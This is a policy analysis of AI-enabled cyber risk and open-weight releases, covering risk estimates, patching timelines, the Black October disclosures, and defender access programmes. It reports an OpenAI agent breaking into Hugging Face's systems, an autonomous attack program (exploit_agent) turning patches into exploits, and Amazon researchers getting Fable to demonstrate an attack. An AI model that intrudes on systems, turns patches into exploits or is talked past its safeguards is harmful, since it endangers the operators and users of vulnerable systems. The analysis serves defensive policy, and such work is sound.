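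For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers started with 10 groups that each attempt 200 attacks a year. They put the chance of success at 6.4% and the damage at about $0.8 million per success. Without help from AI, the groups would carry out 128 successful attacks a year and cause about $102 million of damage.

The researchers then asked nine cybersecurity experts how these quantities would change if attackers had AI models able to solve increasingly difficult security tasks. The experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them, which took so long that they covered only the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight attack models, the researchers simulated five experts by assigning Claude Sonnet 4.5 different professional backgrounds.

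On the ransomware model, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated and human experts agreed closely on the chance of success. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. The researchers therefore warn that the results for the other eight models may be too low.

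In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The simulized experts thought those systems could not yet help much with the sophisticated exploits needed against a large power utility, but that a system able to solve all the test tasks probably could. Today's best systems are much stronger than those of October 2025, so the estimate for a system that solves all the tasks may now be more relevant. Even in that estimate, the number of attackers aiming at large utilities rose more clearly than the number of successful attacks.

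In the simulated experts' estimates, AI increased the number of groups attacking small businesses with ransomware by a larger proportion than the recovery cost per attack. The most likely number of groups rose from 10 without AI to 12 with the systems of October 2025 and 18 with a model that could solve every task. The most likely recovery cost per attack rose from $650,000 to about $760,000.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI models' abilities, as they would with open weights, and did not model how defenders would respond. Their risk models also estimate average yearly damage, which is a problem for a threshold such as SB 1047's because very different risks can have the same average. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on a power grid has an expected cost of $100 million a year, almost the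 same as the 128 ransomware attacks, but only the grid attack could reach $500 million by itself. Murray and colleagues did not model such extreme losses separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation for all cybercrime. It starts from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property. In the paper's main calculations, AI increases the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attack, the chance of success, while the damage per successful attack stays the same. The result is then multiplied by a factor for how people get access to the model, and this factor can be higher for open weights than for a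 public service. The paper describes all these parameters as illustrative, and the evidence for the access factor as the weakest.

On their baseline, a model that increased global cybercrime by 0.1% would add $500 million of damage a year. Few people would notice that increase, and it could happen without any attack on critical infrastructure. The same confusion between yearly totals and single events appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts that set its catastrophic level at $20 billion. One anonymous participant objected that cyberattacks already cost more than that every year.

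Some developers' safety policies avoid this difficulty by setting a threshold for single events, or by not measuring damage at all. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI's policy sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, including from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. The coding company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in attackers' costs. Such a reduction is easier to test for before release than damage is, but it could lead to thousands of small thefts and no large attack.

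### How often infrastructure attacks reach the threshold

No standard estimate exists of how often attacks this large occur. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers and companies still largely use qualitative methods to estimate the likelihood of cyber losses. Counting known cases gives a rough figure, which depends heavily on what counts as damage.

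If only response costs count, the attack on Change Healthcare is the only clear case from 2017 to 2026 of an infrastructure attack that caused $500 million of damage. NotPetya also qualifies if lost business counts. The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss from NotPetya at $250 million to $300 million and FedEx estimated about $400 million, so the combined losses of these two transport companies exceed the threshold. WannaCry hit both hospitals and ordinary businesses, and it qualifies only if the businesses' losses are counted as part of an attack on infrastructure.

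Dropping the infrastructure condition adds JLR and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that a 2024 attack on CDK cost dealers about $1 billion. Counting thefts would also add the credit bureau Equifax, which spent more than $1 billion after hackers stole personal data from it in 2017, and at least four cryptocurrency companies: Coincheck, Ronin, Bybit and Binance.

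| What counts | Attacks, 2017 to 2026 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, response costs only | 1 | 0.1 |
| Infrastructure, with lost business | 2 | 0.2 |
| Infrastructure, with wider losses from the same attack | 3, or 4 with Colonial Pipeline | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Any target, with wider losses | 5, or 6 with Colonial Pipeline | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Any target, with thefts | At least 10 | About 1 |

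The rate that best matches SB 1047 is probably 0.2 attacks per year, or one every five years. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two attacks in ten years. If such attacks happen independently and at a constant rate, that count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 40 years to seven in ten years. Starting the count in 2017 also raises the estimate, because that was an unusually bad year. If those were the only two attacks since 2010, the rate would be about 0.12 per year.

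Other evidence suggests that 0.2 may be too low. Many victims never publish their losses. In 2022, a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, but no reliable figure exists for its cost to the country. *Sovereign by necessity?* also cites the International Monetary Fund's 2024 finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Larger losses would push more attacks over a fixed threshold even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

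At a rate of 0.2 attacks a year, about 82% of years would pass without an infrastructure attack of this size. If a new model doubled the rate, about 67% still would. A year without such an attack after a model's release is therefore weak evidence that the release was safe, and a single attack would also be weak evidence that the model had changed the rate.

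## Whether patching keeps pace with AI-found vulnerabilities

Opponents of withholding weights argue that flaws can be patched, so even a model that is very good at finding them might do little lasting harm. But a patch has to reach each vulnerable system before an attacker does. AI has made it much faster to find flaws and write exploits. It has done less to speed up writing patches, and least to speed up installing them.

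### From discovery to installation

The best recent measurements come from two efforts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the results of a large scan of open-source software. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) traces the repair of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a count by the security company Censys of the servers that installed the PHP patch.

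| Stage | Recent measurement | How much AI speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 12 days from the start of an audit to a working attack on PHP | A great deal |
| Validation | 1,752 of 6,202 apparently serious flaws checked in Anthropic's scan | Somewhat, though people still judge the results |
| Report | 827 confirmed serious flaws still waiting for Anthropic to report them | A little |
| Fix | Two weeks on average in Anthropic's scan, 71 days for PHP (including release) | Somewhat, if the maintainers agree on what to change |
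| Release | About 18 hours from PHP's public warning to its patch | Hardly at all |
| Installation | About 30% of vulnerable PHP services in nine days | Hardly at all |

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

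That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were. They normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic may also have missed patches released without a public notice. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The two-week average probably understates how long fixes take, since it can include only flaws already fixed.

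Maintainers of 281 projects received 1,596 reports across all severities and made 97 fixes, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) still used the May counts, so it is unclear how far maintainers caught up after the 90 days.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. These companies have paid staff and can change their code without persuading a volunteer, so the shortage of labour is worst in open-source projects that many organisations use but few fund.

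PHP is one of these projects. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). One of PHP's developers noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to attack it, and the proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled.

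The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported on 11 August that a flaw in PHP could let an attacker run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The PHP team made the repair its top priority but still needed 71 days to publish a patch. AI tools helped the team reproduce the attacks, while people assessed the reports and chose the fix. Since July the team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI probably also added to the team's work by producing some of these reports.

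### Black October

PHP was the most serious case in the cluster of disclosures and break-ins that people called "Black October". Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that on 17 October a researcher disclosed weak keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites. The PHP patch followed on 21 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, by 22 October GitLab had announced a flaw rated ten, the maximum severity, that affected 12 years of its releases, and Oracle had fixed a Java flaw rated 9.1. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that Microsoft's largest update so far fixed more than 1,400 flaws. Its previous record, set in July, was just over 600, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

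AI's role in these discoveries is clearest for PHP. Calif used OpenAI's models, and the security company Wiz, which reported another route of attack, used its own models. The security consultant Daniel Card said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that even there, a person decided where to look and built on a bug from 2004. Anthropic's Claude apparently helped find many of Microsoft's flaws. eMudhra said only that someone had "possibly" used AI to find its weak keys, and AI's role in finding the GitLab and Oracle flaws is a reasonable guess.

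The PHP patch's release went badly. On the evening of 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. About eight hours later, tools named after the flaws began scanning the internet, according to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*. The security company Chainguard then published software containing the fix more than six hours early, so attackers could study it before most defenders could install it. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took their websites offline as a precaution.

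Patching started fast and then slowed. About 4.3 million services installed the patch on each of the first two full days, 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By 26 October the daily number had fallen to 346,000, IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports. By 30 October, 12.4 million services had moved to a fixed version and 29.6 million had not.

These totals combine services on supported and unsupported versions of PHP. Of the roughly 20 million on supported versions, 11 million were secure after five days. Another 24 million ran older versions, for which PHP published no finished update. It released corrected source code for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but nothing for earlier ones. Some of these older services are safer than their version numbers indicate, because suppliers often add a fix without changing the number. More than half of all PHP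 services don't reveal their version, so nobody has an exact count.

Even though so many systems were unpatched, the damage was smaller than many experts had expected. Three weeks after the patch, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro. In the largest one reported, hackers linked to China took control of 25 servers in four countries. An attack that works in a demonstration often has to be adapted to each real server, which makes mass exploitation difficult.

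A flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, was easier to exploit and had much worse results that spring. It let people in without a password, and several groups appear to have been using it within 24 hours of its disclosure, according to Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…*. By 30 April the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks attacks across the internet, had counted at least 44,000 addresses that were probably compromised, Webhosting.today (2026) reports. The PHP flaw left tens of millions of services vulnerable but had far fewer known victims, so the number of unpatched systems is a poor guide to damage without also considering how hard the flaw is to exploit.

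Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the file-transfer program curl, thinks the flaws AI finds are usually exotic and hard to exploit, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. PHP was hard for most attackers to exploit, though the security company Trail of Bits says it has built a reliable exploit and kept it private, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. But better models should also make difficult exploits easier to write.

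### How a patch reveals the flaw

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the fault was. The release notes often describe the kind of problem. Specialists have worked backwards from patches to find the faults for decades, but this used to take days or weeks, which gave customers time to install the update.

AI has greatly shortened the time needed to write an exploit once a flaw is public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. He is an expert, so a beginner might have needed longer or failed. Attackers have also begun to do this at scale. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that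 in August 2026, four days after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printers, attackers used AI to write and test exploits and then attacked many organisations.

In November, Google reported that its researchers had found a program they call exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Working by itself, the program continually compared popular website software before and after security fixes, wrote exploits and used them on sites that had not installed the fixes. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google had never before seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in through them "without a human in the loop". The server also held stolen data, so at least some of the operator's attacks had succeeded, though not necessarily those that the program ran unaided.

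exploit_agent ran some of its models on the operator's own computers, so those models were almost certainly open-weight. This is stronger evidence than the hints in the Vapor Panda case that attackers run downloaded weights. However, the program also used leading models through hosted services, and the news accounts do not identify which models wrote the exploits.

According to Google, AI is especially useful for flaws that already have a patch, because the model has much less to read than when it searches for an unknown flaw. Google's monthly counts are consistent with this. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose more modestly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. One month of data is too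 little to tell whether attackers are also catching up on zero-days.

Attackers' haste has some disadvantages. After the PHP patch, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them probably written by AI. Many did not work, though defenders still had to check them. Google also found that AI-driven attacks generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. This helps an organisation with people watching its network, but not a utility whose only technician is busy with other work.

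### How much a faster exploit matters

Suppose a patch comes out on day 0, and every 60 days half of the systems that still lack it install it. The share still unpatched on day t is then exp(−t/86.6), where 86.6 is 60 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. If an exploit appears on day t, the average system is then open to attack through it for 86.6 × exp(−t/86.6) days.

An exploit that appears on day 30 produces 61.2 days of exposure per system. If it appears on day 1, exposure rises to 85.6 days, an increase of about 40%. If attackers hit every vulnerable system on the day their exploit is ready, they would reach 71% of systems on day 30 and 99% on day 1, which is also an increase of about 40%. Patching those systems later doesn't remove the intruders.

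The 40% covers only flaws that attackers would have exploited anyway. Most published flaws never get a working exploit, partly because writing one takes an expert's time. If exploits became easier to write, and attackers therefore used two flaws where they previously used one, both on day 1, total exposure would rise from 61.2 to 171.2 days, a factor of 2.8. An increase in the number of usable flaws could therefore matter more than how quickly attackers use each one.

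A half-life of 60 days is realistic for serious flaws. In its 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be exploited. About 8% were still open after a year. If patching had continued at its initial rate, only about 1% would still have been open.

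The model must therefore include a group of systems that nobody ever patches. If that group is 10% of all systems, the share still vulnerable on day t becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−t/86.6). The never-patched systems make up 10% of the vulnerable ones at first, half after about 190 days, and 88% after a year. Because they stay vulnerable indefinitely, total exposure depends on the length of the period measured.

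| Period counted | Extra exposure if the exploit comes on day 1 instead of day 30 | Share of exposure from never-patched systems, with an exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 32% |
| 2 years | 20% | 49% |
| 5 years | 11% | 70% |

Over five years, an exploit that arrives a month earlier increases exposure by only 11%, because most of the exposure comes from systems that would have stayed vulnerable anyway. The PHP figures suggest that for old software, the share of systems that stay unpatched can be much larger than 10%. A model that writes exploits sooner mainly threatens organisations that install patches within weeks or months. Organisations that take longer or never patch are affected more by whether an exploit is written at all than by how soon.

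### Infrastructure

Government deadlines for patching are short. CISA added the PHP flaws to its list on 26 October and gave federal agencies until 29 October to act, eight days after the patch. Its deadlines do not bind private utilities, hospitals or banks.

The rules for the North American power grid allow more time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard requires operators of the more important systems to assess new patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install the patches or write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. An operator can therefore comply while leaving a known flaw unpatched for 70 days, or longer with a plan.

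If an operator always takes the full 70 days to patch, an exploit that arrives on day 1 instead of day 30 increases its exposure from 40 days to 69, or by 73%. For a plant that patches only during an annual shutdown, exposure would rise from 335 days to 364, or by 9%. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to operators that are fairly diligent but can't patch within days.

Operators of industrial equipment often have good reasons to delay patches. A bad update to a controller can stop a production line or a treatment plant, so engineers test it first and install it when the equipment is idle anyway. Industrial equipment can also stay in service for decades, long after its maker has stopped writing patches. Even ordinary computers can go unpatched for months, as happened in English hospitals before the WannaCry attack.

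Writing exploits for such equipment may now be quick too. The Center for AI Safety reports that, after the attacks on French refrigerators, researchers at Claroty used AI to develop working exploits for the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6. An attacker would still have to find the controllers and reach them over a network, but many were evidently reachable.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote during Black October that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). He is almost certainly right if "patch" means installing an update on every vulnerable machine, but that would have been true before AI. Operators can also protect equipment they can't patch by taking its controls off the public internet, requiring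 a second proof of identity for remote access, and keeping the control network separate from the office network. Anthropic recommends measures like these because they improve security without relying on any single patch arriving in time. In the earlier water utility example, a second proof of identity might not have stopped the attackers from using the flaw in the remote-access program, but properly separating the networks could have kept them from getting beyond the billing office's computers.

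### What four to seven months can fix

AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If defenders use a new closed model to find a flaw on the first day of that period, they still have to fix it, publish the patch and get people to install it before an open-weight model can find the same flaw. The table shows the patching model's results for a 60-day half-life and a never-patched group of 10%.

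| Time from discovery to patch | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks, the average in Anthropic's scan | 36% | 19% | 12% |
| 71 days, as for PHP | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 90 days, the usual limit | 72% | 32% | 14% |

Four months is too short for a slow repair like PHP's, since most systems would still be vulnerable. Waiting until month seven cuts the share of vulnerable systems by more than half. Another five months would help much less, because most of the systems still vulnerable at month seven will never be patched. So there is a reasonable case for delaying a release some months beyond the shorter estimate of the lag, but a weak one for delaying it by years to allow more patching.

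The table's assumptions about discovery and validation are optimistic. If the reviewers of Anthropic's scan took three months to review the first 1,752 apparently serious flaws, they would need nearly eight more months at that pace for the remaining 4,450. Many flaws would then have no patch when an open-weight model caught up. Reviewers can start with the most dangerous flaws, but attackers need only one that the reviewers have not reached.

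The table is too pessimistic for some software. Browsers and online services update themselves, so Mozilla's 271 fixes probably reached most Firefox users within weeks. Attackers and defenders also tend to find the same flaws. Anand reported a serious one in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If an open-weight model mostly finds what a closed model found six months earlier, much of what it finds will already have patches. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, expects a couple of frightening years but a net gain in the end, as developers fix decades-old flaws.

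Delaying the release of a model's weights helps only with flaws that defenders find before the release. Software makers will keep publishing patches after it, and anyone with the weights can try to turn each new patch into an exploit within hours. To keep up, operators would have to install important patches in days instead of months, or protect their systems in ways that don't depend on patches. Withholding one model gives them more time to make that change, but less time if attackers can already download another model that writes exploits from patches. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably do this, judging by their ExploitBench scores.

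## Whether defenders need open weights

Defenders can use a capable model without having its weights. A software company can send its code to a closed model and get back a list of flaws, and the list is just as useful if the weights stay on someone else's computers. People who argue for open weights, including the signatories of the industry letter, often start from the claim that defenders need capable models, but that claim alone doesn't show that defenders need the weights. The harm from withholding weights depends on whether better models help defenders more than attackers, and on what defenders can do with downloaded weights that they couldn't do with an account.

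### When more searching helps defenders

A program contains a finite number of flaws, and its makers can look for them before release, when attackers usually can't see the program. Attackers, however, may need to find only one. In their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, examined how these advantages change as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

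To see why this happens, suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender search independently, with the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
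| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

At first, better searching mainly helps attackers, because defenders still miss nearly all the flaws. Once both sides find more than 50% of the flaws, defenders leave so few that attackers start to run out of flaws to exploit. A head start helps defenders a lot in this example. If their model finds 99% of the flaws while attackers find only 50%, the attacker's chance of success falls from 99.7% to about 10%. Publishing the better model's weights would bring both sides to 99% and nearly double the attacker's chance, to 18%.

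Real defenders also have to get their fixes installed. If a utility never patches, the attacker's chance of getting in rises from 18% to almost 100% as searching for flaws improves, and stays there. Amodei's doubt that broad access favours defenders is therefore most convincing for old industrial equipment and least convincing for browsers that update themselves. Nobody knows where most software falls in the table. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox show that a strong model found many flaws, but not how many remained.

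### Whether finding flaws uses them up

The lower rows of the table apply only if each repair leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find. The security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He reasoned that if researchers were using up the flaws in a program, they should find fewer as it aged. Using data on published vulnerabilities, he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the supply of flaws hardly shrinks, announcing one may do more harm than good, because attackers learn about it immediately and many users patch late.

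Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence of depletion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system developed with unusual care for security, and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. About 62% of the flaws predated the study period. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these older flaws became less frequent over time, but the decline was slow, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Rescorla could easily have missed such a slow decline in less detailed data, so the two findings are compatible.

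Rescorla's argument also depends on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw independently. In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-days and their exploits, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% within a year. If every such outsider were an attacker who secretly used the flaw against all systems, keeping quiet about it would expose the average system for roughly 10 days in the first year. Announcing it would expose the average system for roughly 85 days, if patching had the same 60-day half-life as before. Keeping quiet would lead to more total exposure only after almost three years.

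AI makes keeping quiet about a flaw a worse choice. If similar models lead attackers to half of the same flaws within a year, announcing a flaw becomes the better choice after about 11 months. Eleven people reported Anand's online-shop flaw within six weeks, which suggests that some flaws now have a much higher rediscovery rate than RAND's. AI may also reduce the stock of old flaws faster than the human researchers who examined OpenBSD did. But developers keep adding new code, and if they use AI to write more of it, they may add flaws faster too.

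Before releasing new code, defenders can check it with the strongest model, leaving attackers only the vulnerabilities the model missed. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), some companies in the project already use Mythos Preview for such checks. Companies with this access benefit from the model without having its weights.

### Why Hugging Face switched to an open model

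The best evidence that an account with a closed-model provider may not be enough comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff had to interpret a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first sent the log to closed models. It was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

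The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate it did in hours what usually takes days. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes a later account from Hugging Face, which says that open-weight models deciphered most of the attacker's encrypted material.

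Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful. But OpenAI, which had no such interest, confirmed that the investigation was already using open models when OpenAI's team made contact. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that other defenders have had similar trouble with refusals.

The closed models failed here because of their safeguards. A provider could have prevented this by approving Hugging Face for a less restricted service before the attack. Hugging Face advises others to have a model vetted and ready in advance, because an approval that takes a week is of little use to a company with an intruder in its network. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

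GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at writing exploits, but the investigators mainly needed a model that would read malicious code without refusing. This is a good reason for some capable model to have open weights, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of every stronger model that follows. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had to try an older open model, and nobody has tested whether one would have been good enough.

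### Private code, cost and small organisations

Running GLM-5.2 locally also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left Hugging Face's systems. Closed providers often need to keep what customers send. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and admits that the policy hurts it with customers. A company that has just found 50 unpatched flaws in its own product has good reason to keep the list off another company's servers.

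Many businesses already keep their code with a cloud provider, so they may prefer a local model but don't need one. For a defence contractor with classified systems, a local model may be the only legal option. It may also be the only practical option on a control network with no internet connection, because a hosted model would require a connection that careful operators avoid.

The savings are less certain. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs about eight H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a week of continuous use costs about $4,000. That is cheap for a company under attack, but somebody still has to set up the model and check its answers. A small utility with one part-time technician would more likely use a hosted copy of an open model. Competition between hosts keeps the price down, but the utility loses the privacy of running the model locally.

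A small utility also rarely has the source code of the software it runs. In the earlier example, the maker of the remote-access program could use a model to find the flaw and write the patch, whereas the utility could only install it. A model could still help the technician check settings or read alerts, but publishing the weights doesn't give the technician the time or training to use them.

Volunteer maintainers of open-source software have the code, but they usually lack money for a model and time to sort through its findings. Some also work under pseudonyms and may not want to prove their identity to an American company to get a less restricted model.

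### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Access that nobody can cut off is the hardest benefit of open weights to replace, as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to selected defenders. The government's order arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and both models were offline for everyone that day.

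The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, whose developer, Moonshot, usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the report, but if Anthropic is right, a defender with a downloaded copy of Kimi could have kept finding such flaws throughout the suspension.

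Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. These partners were American organisations. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for access when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced the return of both models the next day. A European power company in the programme could therefore have waited longer than an American one with the same needs.

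Switching to another American supplier would not have fully solved the problem. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Older closed models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, remained available, so defenders lost the newest capabilities but could still get help from AI. When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

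Defenders could have used open-weight models during the suspension, but none matched Mythos in June. Anthropic could have prevented the outage of less than three weeks by publishing Mythos's weights, but attackers would then have had the model permanently.

A government can also restrict the use of open weights, even though it can't delete them. In July, US officials reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models, and a bank would have obeyed such a ban. Downloaded weights protect law-abiding defenders well against a supplier's decisions and a foreign government's orders, but much less against their own government.

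### Who gets access through Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic and OpenAI both give selected defenders more cyber capability than the public gets. Anthropic started its programme, Glasswing, in April 2026, and OpenAI expanded its own, Daybreak, in August.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 200 organisations by June | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September |
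| Models | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, or the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Entry | By invitation, after meeting security requirements | By application, with identity checks, monitoring and limits on use |
| Published results | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by late May | 458 patches accepted by open-source projects |

Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Wingrove and Metz name Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft among its members. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. The company estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such companies makes sense because one repair by a widely used supplier protects every customer who installs it.

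Most defenders still had no access. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total is 200,000, the members in June were only 0.1% of that number.

The known repairs are also few compared with the flaws. For example, only 75 patches followed Anthropic's scan of open-source software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that almost nothing had been patched and that the company asks people to trust figures without details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Later ExploitBench scores show Mythos leading in writing exploits, which is a different skill. Partners may have fixed many flaws in their own products without announcing it, but outsiders can't check that.

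Daybreak is larger and has two levels, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives most members GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen the public version. Daybreak Red gives approved specialists GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests of advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits, the public version completed 1.5%, Blue 2.0% and Red 95.0%.

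Blue therefore gives defenders almost nothing extra for the most sensitive work. A researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable has to qualify for Red. Blue is meant for tasks such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins. It might well have processed Hugging Face's logs, though OpenAI published no completion rate for those tasks.

OpenAI has published more about repairs than Anthropic has about its partners' work. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, in which experts check a model's findings and test patches before sending them to maintainers. Participants include curl and the programming languages Go and Python, according to ITPro. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 projects, 1,885 possible flaws and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. That acceptance rate, about 69%, suggests that most of the patches were good. But OpenAI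 chose and reported these figures itself, and an accepted patch still has to reach users.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or central part, of a popular operating system. Any of them could give an intruder greater control of a computer. Google has fixed a serious flaw that the model found in Chrome, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the kernel flaws have a patch.

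#### The $1 billion offer

In September OpenAI announced $1 billion of subsidised access to its AI cybersecurity tools over about six months, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The programme is meant for defenders with little money: water and power utilities, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. More than 100 companies had signed an open letter in August urging AI developers to provide this kind of help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*.

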